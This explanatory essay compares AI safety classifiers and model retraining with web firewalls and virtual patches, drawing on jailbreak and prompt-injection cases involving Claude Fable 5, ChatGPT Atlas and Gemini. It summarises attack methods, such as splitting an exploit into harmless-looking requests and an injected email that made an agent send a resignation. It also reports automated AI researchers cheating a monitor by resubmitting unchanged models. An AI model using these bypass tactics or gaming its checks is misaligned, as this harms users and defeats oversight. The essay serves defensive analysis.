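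Working time is easier to compare across the two fields, though only roughly. Ethiack's agent bypassed one setting of open-appsec in 30 seconds. Davidson and Mayer spent about ten hours trying to disguise their exploit from Cloudflare's React2Shell rule before they got past it with padding. That is similar to the six or seven hours the UK institute's experts needed for well-defended AI systems, but Davidson and Mayer already had a working exploit and knew the flaw better than almost anyone. These times apply only to finding the bypass. Anyone who receives a copy can use it within minutes, until the developer updates the filter.

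## Claude Fable 5 and the classifier update of June 2026

In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, following a report that researchers had got past its safeguards. Anthropic took the model offline for all users and brought it back 19 days later with a new classifier. Like Microsoft in 2022, Anthropic responded to a particular attack on a product already in use by changing the filter.

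### A release with a fallback

Anthropic released one underlying model in two versions on June 9. Mythos 5 went only to partners in Project Glasswing, a program for organizations that defend important software, because Anthropic considered the model better than any other at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. Fable 5 went to everyone, with classifiers covering cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to train a rival model on its answers, and work on building frontier AI models.

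When one of these classifiers flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it and the user gets a notice. This is called a fallback. Developers who connect their own software to Fable 5 get a refusal instead, unless they set up the fallback themselves.

A WAF that blocks a request gives the attacker nothing, whereas a fallback may still give them Opus 4.8's answer. The classifiers therefore mainly withhold what Fable 5 can do and Opus 4.8 can't. A false positive also does less damage with a fallback, because a legitimate user still gets help. The blogger thezvi argues in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that without the filter, Anthropic would realistically have held the model back, and users would have used Opus all the time instead of in about 5% of cases.

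That 5% comes from the launch announcement, in which Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The figure includes sessions in which the classifiers correctly blocked a request, so false positives affected fewer sessions than that. The 5% figure is much higher than the 0.05% of requests that Cunningham and colleagues' final system flagged, but a session can contain many requests, and Fable 5's classifiers covered far more subjects.

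The average also hides large differences between users. Anthropic had deliberately blocked almost all biology questions, so a biologist would have got little use out of Fable 5. thezvi had encountered only one block, when he asked the model about its own safety documentation. According to Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, examples of blocked requests were already spreading online and the filters appeared "quite sensitive".

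Business customers also had to accept that Anthropic would begin keeping all traffic to its Mythos-class models, which include Fable 5, for 30 days, partly to study new jailbreaks and false positives. OWASP asks for full logging before an incident for similar reasons, but there a website's owner is logging visits to its own site, whereas Anthropic's logs contain its customers' work.

### The safety margin

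Anthropic set the classifiers to block many requests that it thought were probably harmless, and calls this group of requests the safety margin. In July, Anthropic published the four categories of cybersecurity work that the classifiers are meant to distinguish:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware, stealing data, hiding an attack from security software | Block |
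| High-risk dual use | Writing exploits, penetration testing, finding vulnerabilities that other widely available models can't easily find | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding vulnerabilities that other models can find | Allow many requests, but block a large share as a margin |
| Benign use | Debugging, secure coding, analyzing logs | Allow, though some requests fall within the margin |

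A skill is "dual use" if both attackers and defenders need it. A penetration tester and an attacker may send the same request, and the classifier usually can't check whether the sender has permission from the system's owner.

The margin is meant to limit what an attacker gains from a partly successful disguise. Suppose a disguise makes any request look slightly safer than it is. If the classifier blocked only clearly dangerous requests, the disguise might be enough to get an exploit written. With a wide margin, it may only get the model to scan a public server, which Anthropic would have been fairly willing to allow anyway. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak and distinguishes it from narrow harmful jailbreaks, which produce one specific kind of dangerous help, and from universal ones.

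WAF administrators make a similar trade-off when they choose a stricter setting, such as F5's strict policy in Check Point's test. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, and said it had accepted the extra false positives to release the model sooner.

A margin helps most against disguises that change the classifier's judgment only a little. If a technique makes a request for ransomware look like a request for a recipe, the classifier may judge it safe enough to fall outside the margin. The margin also applies only within a single exchange, so an attacker may be able to split a dangerous task into pieces that are each clearly safe.

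### Tests before the release

An external bug bounty had produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours of testing, according to the launch announcement. The UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in a short initial test.

Anthropic also ran an automated attacker, a language model that tried to get help with short hacking tasks. It had 400 turns and could return to an earlier point in the conversation whenever the classifiers blocked it. According to the system card (Anthropic, 2026), the attacker completed 5% of tasks with Fable 5, 57% with Opus 4.8 and 73% with the older Opus 4.7, each with its own standard safeguards.

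This is stronger evidence than a test with fixed jailbreaks because the attacker could adapt. But the tasks were mostly simple, and some only required encrypting files on a remote server. Anthropic argues that the remaining 5% therefore doesn't indicate a serious weakness. The simple tasks also make the result less informative about long, realistic attacks, although Anthropic said it had not yet seen a successful jailbreak on those.

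Outside testers had mixed results:

- Trajectory Labs found a way to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. It had developed the method against an earlier version of the safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. It also found jailbreaks for several simpler tasks, but they didn't work on other tasks. Another five days with a technique called Boundary Point Jailbreaking produced some single answers and no universal jailbreak.
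- 10a Labs spent about 20 hours trying to get the model to write ransomware and failed. It found that the classifiers reacted to the overall pattern of an attack as well as to suspicious words.
- ALICE found that blocking was inconsistent for borderline requests, but couldn't complete any of the assigned tasks.
- An unnamed partner tried single harmful requests, with and without 30 public jailbreaks, and Fable 5 complied with none.

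Trajectory Labs, 10a Labs and ALICE mostly attacked a version of Opus 4.8 with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Some of their failures may reflect the limits of Opus 4.8, because an attacker who got past similar classifiers on Fable 5 would have a more capable model to work with.

### Amazon's report and the export controls

The government acted on Friday, June 12, after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the researchers' prompts led the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

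This doesn't contradict the bounty's reported result, which concerned universal jailbreaks. Anthropic describes Amazon's method as giving access to only one kind of task.

The government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using them, even inside the United States. The controls took effect immediately, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in, so it suspended both models for everyone.

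Anthropic does not quote any official explaining why the bypass called for export controls. The order's terms suggest that officials were worried foreign attackers could use the models to find weaknesses in American software. That concern is reasonable in principle, and Anthropic partly shares it. It blocks advanced vulnerability finding because that can be the start of an attack.

Anthropic disputed how serious this bypass was. It reported that Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from the previous year. Anthropic concluded that the method gave access only to routine defensive work that the safety margin happened to cover.

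If those results are right, attackers gained little from the examples in Amazon's report, because they could have used another model. The comparison is less informative about what the method might have found in other software, since weaker models can match Fable 5 on easy vulnerabilities even if Fable 5 is far better at difficult ones. Anthropic says the reported technique exposed none of the model's unique abilities, but it had a strong commercial interest in that conclusion and published no test of whether the same prompts would have worked on harder software.

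Anthropic spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with Amazon and the government. On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organizations. On June 30, the government lifted the controls on Fable 5, and the model was available again the next day.

### The new classifier as a virtual patch

While Fable 5 was offline, Anthropic trained an improved classifier to block the behavior described in Amazon's report. Anthropic says it stops that specific technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker.

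The update fits OWASP's definition of a virtual patch fairly well. Anthropic knew of a specific attack, changed the layer that screens requests, and presented that change as the remedy. The update also had the usual side effect of flagging more harmless requests, in this case during routine coding and debugging, though Anthropic didn't say how many more.

The speed of the classifier update is hard to compare with the other cases. The classifier was ready at most 18 days after the order, compared with two days for Microsoft's first Exchange rule and about 16 hours for a typical Sangfor update. But those 18 days included a joint review with the government, and Anthropic didn't say how long the training took. The model was also unavailable during the delay, so users of the technique couldn't continue.

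The 99% figure covers only the technique Amazon reported. Poireault (2026) repeats it in the trade magazine Infosecurity, in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, but the figure comes from Anthropic. *Redeploying Fable 5* doesn't include the number of attempts used to calculate the figure or a success rate for altered versions of the technique.

Blocking altered versions of an attack matters more than blocking the original. Microsoft's first Exchange rule also blocked the exploit it was written for, but a slightly altered one bypassed it within days. The updated classifier in Peng and colleagues' benchmark was likewise much weaker against altered strategies than against known ones. Amazon's technique may have worked differently from any in that benchmark, but the result suggests that 99% is too optimistic an estimate for variants.

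The new classifier's extra false positives are some indirect evidence that it recognizes more than Amazon's exact prompts. A classifier that had memorized their wording would be unlikely to flag ordinary debugging. It may have learned a broader category, such as requests to look for faults in code. That would make it harder to get past the classifier by varying the technique, but it would also explain why the update interfered with programmers' work.

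The only outside assessment in Anthropic's announcement comes from researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, who tested the safeguards from before and after the update. Anthropic says they agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The assessment includes no numbers, and because it covers the old safeguards too, it doesn't show how much the new classifier improved them. The praise for the old safeguards is also odd, since a bypass of them had led to export controls, unless CAISI shared Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor.

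An independent test could settle much of this. Testers would need Amazon's prompts, a set of variants written without access to the new classifier, and further variants from attackers who could see what it blocked. They would also need to run ordinary coding requests through both versions of the classifier to compare how often each wrongly blocked them. Anthropic has since promised that when it responds to significant jailbreaks, it will share new safeguards with the government for independent testing.

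### A severity scale for jailbreaks

Part of the dispute arose because AI developers and governments had no agreed way to rate the severity of a jailbreak. Web security has long had one for vulnerabilities, so administrators knew from React2Shell's score of 10.0 that they had to act at once. Anthropic began drafting an equivalent for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners, and published an early version in July.

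The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four points and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far it takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have.
- **Breadth:** how many different targets or kinds of attack it works on. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores zero.
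- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill in prompting it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker can obtain the technique. A public jailbreak gets the full score.

If the capability gain is zero, the assessor rates the jailbreak CJS-0 and stops there. Otherwise the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may not lower but may raise, for example if several jailbreaks can be combined or no quick remedy exists.

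Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that let a model find it that month, before any other tool could, would have been serious. The same jailbreak would give an attacker no capability gain today, because every scanner now detects the vulnerability.

By that standard, the Amazon bypass would probably be CJS-0 if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right. All Fable 5 users would then have lost access for 19 days because of a jailbreak in the lowest category. The government might reply that nobody could be sure of the category on June 12, three days after the release, and that assessing a jailbreak takes time.

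Measuring severity against other models makes sense if the aim is to estimate the extra harm from one jailbreak, but it could lower standards across the industry. If several developers' models share a weakness, each developer can call its own jailbreak harmless because the other models give the same help. Somebody would have to assess the weakness across all the models, because scoring each jailbreak separately doesn't do that.

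The scale is meant to determine how fast a developer responds. For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks, Anthropic promises to start deploying preliminary mitigations as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. However, Anthropic sets no time limit for confirming a report, so its promise, like Vercel's thirty minutes, doesn't cover the whole period in which an attack can succeed.

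To find jailbreaks before attackers do, Anthropic opened a program on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. The severity scale should help sort the reports, since people disagree about what counts as a jailbreak. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic responded to one researcher's public claim of a jailbreak by saying that Fable 5 had not produced some of the outputs and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. The company also pointed out that getting the model to stop refusing doesn't switch off the classifiers.

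### Reducing the false positives

Once Fable 5 was back, most of the published changes made its filters less restrictive:

| Date | Change | Effect reported by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| June 9 | Fable 5 released | Fallback in under 5% of sessions |
| July 1 | Fable 5 returns with the new cybersecurity classifier | More harmless coding requests flagged |
| August 7 | New biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks |
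| September 1 | Fable 5.1 released | Fewer cybersecurity false positives than Fable 5 at launch |
| November 9 | Fable 5.2 released | About 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 |

The August update shows how much work it takes to narrow a broad filter. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's constitution to describe permitted uses in more detail, asked internal and external experts to comment, and produced new training data. It then retrained the classifier and checked that it still caught harmful and dual-use requests. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), users should see far fewer fallbacks when they ask about symptoms, lab results or schoolwork. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, by then Claude Opus 5, so professional biologists gained much less than other users.

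The 85% figure comes from Anthropic's own testing and counts all biology fallbacks, including correct ones. Most of the drop is probably due to fewer false positives, because the launch version blocked nearly the whole subject. Anthropic made that correction 59 days after the release, whereas it tightened the cybersecurity classifier within 18 days of the government's order. A company has good reason to close a dangerous gap before it removes an inconvenience, but users may be left with a hurried filter for months as a result.

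Fable 5.1 reduced false positives partly through a rule change that lets all users look for vulnerabilities in source code. It still blocks searches for vulnerabilities in compiled programs, the form in which companies usually distribute software, because attackers often have only the compiled version, while defenders usually have the source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 also reports that the classifier blocked significantly fewer purely defensive coding sessions, so it improved even on work that the old rules permitted.

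Fable 5.1 therefore allows work similar to what Amazon reported. In a later test by the security company Gray Swan, an automated attacker got Fable 5.1 to identify known vulnerabilities in source code and sometimes to write inputs that demonstrated them. Anthropic didn't count this as a bypass because its current policy permits both. If Amazon's researchers had also given the model source code, most of what they reported in June would have been allowed by September. Cloudflare similarly made its Next.js login rule optional, though the underlying flaw was plainly dangerous.

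The November release continued the trend, with about 60% fewer cybersecurity blocks and 40% fewer biology blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). If nearly all blocks concerned these two subjects, an overall drop of 55% would mean that about three-quarters of Fable 5.1's blocks were for cybersecurity. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before, but this needs separate evidence because a developer can always reduce blocks by letting more attacks through.

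Multiplying these percentages wouldn't give the total reduction since June, because some measure fallbacks, some measure blocks and some measure only false positives. The mix of requests also probably changed as users learned what Fable would answer.

Anthropic also makes exceptions for particular users. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organizations that do beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research to apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. A WAF's rule exclusions serve the same purpose, but they usually depend on where the text appears rather than who sent it. Considering who is asking deals with the main difficulty of dual-use requests, which is that the same words can come from an attacker or a defender. However, somebody has to check the applicants, and a stolen account could be valuable. According to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos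 5.2*, the cybersecurity program now covers several Claude models.

### Attacks on the later version

On September 1, Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5 or Fable 5.1. A critical jailbreak has to be broad, easy to use and easy to find as well as dangerous, so the statement may not cover a narrow jailbreak that a skilled attacker kept secret.

Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5 against Anthropic's automated attacker, even though it blocked fewer harmless requests. 10a Labs sent more than 6,700 prompts and got nothing it could turn into a weapon. Gray Swan's attacker tried 100 harmful and 100 dual-use questions and got useful information on only two, both dual-use.

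Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests trying to reproduce exploits for publicly documented vulnerabilities. It found no universal jailbreak and never got a complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone. It reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic dismissed one because the model had only found and repaired a vulnerability, which the company's policy allows.

In the other 10 attempts, the testers divided the task into requests that looked defensive or educational, such as a test to confirm that a repair worked. They never told Fable 5.1 what the target was. Six of these attempts produced no working exploit, and the other four produced one with help from a less capable model. In three of the four, the less capable model assembled the exploit from Fable 5.1's material. In the fourth, which targeted Log4Shell, Fable 5.1 wrote several components in separate conversations and ran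 the script that combined them, while the other model wrote the part that aimed the attack.

Anthropic notes that the weaker model supplied the critical steps each time, and expects that such models could produce comparable results on their own. That expectation may well be right for well-known older vulnerabilities, which many public sources describe. It would be less reassuring for a new vulnerability if the pieces Fable supplied included the difficult part.

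Even a classifier that reads questions and answers together can't recognize a divided task if the attacker assembles the pieces elsewhere. A stricter classifier would block harmless repairs and programming exercises, because each request is harmless by itself. Investigators can also look for divided tasks by comparing requests from separate conversations in Anthropic's 30-day logs, but an attacker could spread the requests over several accounts, and the investigation may come after the exploit is finished.

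## Retraining the model as the slower fix

Anthropic responded to Amazon's report with a new classifier. It could instead have retrained Fable 5 to refuse such requests itself, the nearest equivalent of a code fix. Retraining usually takes longer than a classifier update because the main model does far more than sort text into harmful and harmless, so there is more to train and check.

### From one bad answer to a new release

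Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026), in *A3*, automated much of this work. A3 is a group of language-model agents that start from one example of bad behavior and retrain the model to avoid it. The researchers tested it on small open models, and one of the problems they gave it was a type of jailbreak that combines several simple tricks in a single prompt. A3 covers the first three of the steps below, and a company with customers also has to carry out the last two:

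1. Collect attacks. A3 guesses why the jailbreak worked, writes prompts to test the guess and uses the results to make the next one. It also writes harmless prompts of a similar form. Peng and colleagues' proliferation method does much the same for classifiers, but a classifier needs only a label for each prompt, while the main model needs a good answer to learn from.
2. Train the model further. A3 mixes the new examples with ordinary training data so that the model keeps its other skills. It went through 30 rounds of adjusting the mixture and the training settings. On a commercial model, each round would use far more computing power than training a small classifier.
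3. Check for lost abilities and new refusals. Zhang and colleagues wanted the model to fail on fewer than 5% of harmful prompts, lose no more than 1% on general tests and refuse as few harmless prompts as possible. A faulty classifier can only block too much or too little, whereas retraining can make a model worse at anything it does.
4. Evaluate safety. The developer has to look for other kinds of bad behavior, some of which appear only during long tasks. Even thorough tests can miss them. After reviewing cybersecurity incidents that involved its models, Anthropic said its pre-release audits had given no warning of such serious misbehavior. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise with a faulty setup and no permitted solution.
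5. Release the model. A new version may change answers that have nothing to do with the jailbreak, so business customers may want to test their own products again before they switch.

Further training can damage a model's general abilities. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, training settings that had worked on Qwen 2.5 cut Llama 3.1's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 46% to 12%. To prevent this, A3 devoted 85% of Llama's training to ordinary data, which left 15% for the safety problem and produced a smaller improvement. The researchers therefore recommend adding safety examples to the general training of a new model instead of retraining a finished one. That is probably safer, but users would have to wait for the next model.

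Zhang and colleagues don't report how many hours A3 took. OpenAI and Google have each described retraining a commercial product against attacks, and neither account includes the time from discovery to release.

### How prompt injection differs from a jailbreak

Both companies were defending against prompt injection, in which hostile text in a document, email or web page contains instructions for the model. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes indirect prompt injections from jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. The victim of an indirect prompt injection is a user who has asked for something harmless, such as a summary of new emails. One of those emails might contain an instruction to forward the others to the attacker.

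A model that refuses every dangerous question could still obey that email, because forwarding messages is an ordinary task. To resist it, the model has to recognize that the instruction didn't come from the user. The attacker's task also differs, since many answers can count as a successful jailbreak, while an injection may have to make the model send particular information to a particular address. Success rates for injections therefore can't be used as estimates for jailbreaks, although developers train against both in a similar way.

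### OpenAI's automated attacker

ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's web browser, has an agent mode that can click, type and act in the user's accounts. Soon after the browser launched in October 2025, people posted examples of successful prompt injections on social media. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's security chief, Dane Stuckey, said the company was building systems to detect and block attack campaigns quickly and was also working on the model's robustness. OpenAI thus planned from the start to use both quick filters and retraining.

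OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an update announced on December 22. OpenAI had trained a language model to attack the browser agent, rewarding it for successful injections. The attacker works in a loop:

1. It writes an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator runs the browser agent on the injection and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
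3. The attacker uses the record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before it settles on a final version.

OpenAI's attacker can see the agent's full reasoning, which gives it an advantage over outsiders. In one attack, it put a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email, followed its instructions and sent the chief executive a resignation in the user's name.

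OpenAI then trained the agent against the attacker, focusing on the attacks that still worked, and released the new version to all Atlas users. It also used records of the attacks to improve its monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's prompt and other protections around the model.

OpenAI published no attack success rate from before or after the update, so outsiders can't tell how much it helped. Because the company strengthened several defenses at once, even a large drop in that rate wouldn't show how much retraining had contributed. The timing is also unclear, but if OpenAI discovered this class of attacks after launching Atlas, it took at most about two months to release the retrained model. The delay mattered less than it would have after a public jailbreak, if nobody else had found the same attacks.

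### Gemini before and after

Google published success rates for injection attacks on Gemini. Shi and colleagues at Google DeepMind wrote varied simulated conversations in which Gemini handled private information and used tools such as email. Automated attackers then produced thousands of injections that worked in these conversations.

To get an example of the right response to each successful injection, the researchers added a warning to the end of the prompt telling the model not to reveal private information. They kept the responses in which the model ignored the attacker and did what the user asked. They trained Gemini 2.5 on these responses and also used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good behavior.

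In the main tests, the attacker tried to make Gemini send out the user's passport number, either by email or in a calendar event. The training had included the email tool but not the calendar tool. Two of the attack methods, TAP and Actor Critic, write injections in ordinary language, while Beam Search looks for strings of random-looking text. All three adapted to the model they were attacking. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

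| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 | Email, Gemini 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 | Calendar, Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% | 100% | 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% | 98.6% | 0% |

The average fell from 89% to 42%, a drop of slightly more than half. Shi and colleagues call this a reduction of about 47%, but they mean percentage points. Nearly all of the protection against Beam Search carried over to the calendar tool, but hardly any of the protection against TAP did. TAP also needed half as many queries to build its best calendar attack on Gemini 2.5 as on Gemini 2.0.

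The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training, because Gemini 2.5 differed from Gemini 2.0 in many other ways. It was more capable, for example, which the researchers think probably made it easier to attack in ordinary language. A fairer test would compare Gemini 2.5 with and without the extra training.

Injections designed for Gemini 2.0 succeeded 92% of the time against that model and 18% of the time against Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated the new model's robustness if they had tested it only with these old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* reports the same problem with published defenses. Adaptive attacks succeeded at least 96% of the time against three defenses that relied on training the model, and over 90% of the time against three of four separate detectors.

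One of the most effective defenses outside the model was the warning the researchers had used to create the training data. In the calendar test, adding it to the prompt cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%, while moving to the retrained Gemini 2.5 without the warning cut it only to 94.6%. With both, TAP succeeded 6.2% of the time. But the warning can interfere with legitimate requests, such as asking the model to send a passport number to a travel agent.

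Google found no noticeable loss of general ability. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about as well as other leading models on LMArena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. This suggests the model still works well for ordinary use, though a ranking based on people's preferences could miss a decline in a specialized skill.

### Is retraining still slow?

Companies now release new versions of commercial models often enough that a fix may not have to wait long. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 69 days after that. If a jailbreak appeared at a random time between those releases and the next version always fixed it, users would wait 39 days on average. Microsoft's code fix for Exchange also came 39 days after its first rule.

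That estimate is optimistic because a jailbreak found shortly before a release would probably come too late for training and testing. It also rests on only two intervals from one company, and a new version number doesn't mean the developer trained the model against a particular jailbreak.

AI systems may be able to shorten the research needed for retraining. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten kinds of bad behavior to correct in small open models, including giving in to jailbreaks and obeying injected instructions. For each problem, five copies of Claude worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each copy read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up and submitted the code to an automated monitor. If the monitor approved, the copy trained the small model for about 30 minutes on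 a single processor and shared the score with the others.

The score measured how much of the gap to a perfect result the training had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (perfect score − original score)

A model that went from resisting 60% of jailbreaks to resisting 90% would have closed three-quarters of the gap to full resistance. Chen and colleagues combined the results of several tests so that a method got no credit unless it improved all of them. The jailbreak tests included role-play, reworded requests and strings of odd characters.

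According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. They also beat the original models on tests Claude had never seen. Claude overtook the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours on the seven problems for which human researchers had submitted ideas. The humans had up to eight hours each but couldn't test and revise their ideas, whereas Claude's result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

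In a trial closer to commercial practice, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, taken before most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it closed 65% of the gap on all ten problems together, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8. The best method used only about 2,400 training examples.

Sixty hours is not much longer than the 16 to 24 hours Sangfor needs to update its classifier. But it covers only the search for a method and the accompanying automated tests, not the wider safety evaluation or the release. The ten problems were also well known and already had tests, whereas somebody would first have to write tests for a new jailbreak.

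The training also had side effects. In the experiments on small models, the best methods against jailbreaks and injections each lowered the score on an instruction-following test by 9.5 to 12 points. Chen and colleagues accepted these methods because their check was too imprecise to reject methods that lost less than about 11 to 13 points. They also tested only mathematics, general knowledge and instruction-following, so they could have missed other losses.

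A monitor also caught the automated researchers cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of the reported methods came from cheating, but a developer that relied on automated retraining would have to check for it every time.

Designing and running the training may therefore no longer be the slowest part, at least for familiar problems. Testing will be harder to speed up. Chen and colleagues expect some failures to appear only after an AI agent has worked for days, and a developer may need many such runs to tell whether a fix works.

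### Why SQL injection has a better fix

The filter might still be needed even if retraining were instant. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that prompt injection may never have a complete fix.

Developers can fix SQL injection in the application's code by using a parameterized query. The vulnerable WordPress plugin in OWASP's example pasted the visitor's value into its database command. With a parameterized query, the plugin would send the database a command with a placeholder, such as `WHERE id = ?`, and supply the value separately. If a visitor then entered `1' or 1='1`, the database would treat the whole string as an ID to look up and never run any part of it as a command, however the attacker rewrote it.

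A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the attacker's email as one sequence of tokens, with no separate channel for data, and predicts what comes next. Developers can mark which parts are data or train the model to give some parts priority, but David C points out that these methods only add a distinction that the underlying technology doesn't enforce.

He recommends limiting the damage instead. An agent reading a stranger's email should have no more power than the developer would give that stranger, so it shouldn't be able to send money or forward private files. Ordinary software can enforce these limits whatever the model outputs. Turning off remote PowerShell on Exchange servers worked similarly, by removing a power the attacker needed.

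*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts to inject instructions into 13 models. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a harmful action and hid it from the user. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is evidence that some models have much stronger built-in robustness than others.

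Every model failed sometimes, and participants kept finding successful attacks at a roughly constant rate throughout the competition. At a 0.5% success rate, an attacker would need about 200 attempts on average. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last even though Google had trained the Gemini 2.5 family to resist injections, which is another reason not to rely on training. But the competition doesn't show how much of the difference between models came from training, and participants could see more of the agent's conversation than a real attacker usually can.

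OpenAI and Google largely agree with the NCSC. OpenAI says prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and Shi and colleagues consider training necessary but insufficient. The remaining disagreement is about how much risk is acceptable. A company might reasonably let an agent with a 0.5% failure rate sort newsletters but not approve payments.

David C's argument applies only partly to jailbreaks. The user of a chatbot is supposed to give it instructions, so separating instructions from data wouldn't help. Limiting what the model can do doesn't help much when the answer itself is harmful, as with directions for making a weapon. The developer then has to rely on the model's refusals and classifiers, and neither can guarantee that every harmful request fails.

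### Whether developers ever remove the filter

None of the three companies dropped its other defenses after releasing a new model. OpenAI strengthened the protections around Atlas when it released the retrained agent. Google runs other safeguards around Gemini and recommends combining them with training. Anthropic kept classifiers on Fable 5.1 and 5.2. They blocked fewer requests, which Anthropic attributed to better classifiers and looser rules, not to the models no longer needing them. Other developers may have retired a classifier without announcing it.

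Developers have less reason to retire a classifier than a website's owner has to delete a WAF rule. The owner can check that no vulnerable copy of the program is still running, whereas a developer can only check that the attacks it has tried no longer work, and Gemini's results against old injections show that this can be misleading. A classifier also usually covers a whole subject, so removing it after fixing one jailbreak would expose the model to the others it blocks.

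Before removing a classifier, a developer could switch it off in a private test and have skilled attackers try to break the retrained model alone. If they succeeded no more often than with the classifier on, the classifier would be adding little. Google's calendar test made this kind of comparison for the warning in the prompt, and TAP's success rate against the retrained model was 15 times as high without the warning.

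## How much exposure a filter removes before the fix

A filter deployed early that misses some attacks can prevent more harm than a complete fix deployed late. Comparing the two requires a measure that combines the delay with how many attacks get through. In his security newsletter, *Crypto-Gram*, Schneier (2000) wrote about the "window of exposure" that opens when a flaw exists and closes once people have installed the patch. A later issue, *Crypto-Gram* (2001), describes the window as the area under a graph of danger against time.

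### Half the protection in ten minutes

Suppose attacks arrive at a steady rate from the moment a flaw becomes known. A filter starts working at time f and lets through a share b of the attacks that would otherwise succeed. The full fix arrives at time T. Every attack succeeds before f, and a share b succeeds between f and T, so:

exposure = f + b(T − f)

The result is in hours of full exposure. Ten hours behind a filter that stops half the attacks count the same as five hours with no filter.

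OWASP prefers a 50% reduction in 10 minutes to a 100% reduction in 48 hours. If the filter goes live after 10 minutes (about 0.17 hours) and the code fix still arrives at hour 48, exposure is 0.17 + 0.5 × 47.83, or about 24.1 hours, compared with 48 hours without the filter. OWASP is therefore right as long as the filter doesn't delay the fix.

If the filter delays the fix, each hour of delay reduces its advantage by half an hour, and the advantage is gone if the fix arrives after about 95.8 hours. In general, the fix can arrive as late as f + (T − f)/b before the filter increases total exposure. A filter that misses 10% of attacks could therefore delay the same fix by more than two weeks without increasing exposure. Delays this long do happen, as when Rackspace took 24 days to install the Exchange update.

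For jailbreak classifiers, the benchmark by Peng and colleagues provides two possible values of b: 0.4% for known strategies and 6.4% for altered ones. Suppose a classifier update takes 16 hours, as it typically does at Sangfor, and a retrained model that fixes the problem arrives after 39 days, the average wait estimated from Anthropic's release dates:

| Share of attacks still getting through | Exposure over 39 days |
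|---|---|
| 0.4% (known strategies) | 0.8 days |
| 6.4% (altered strategies) | 3.1 days |
| 50% (a guess for attackers who adapt) | 19.8 days |

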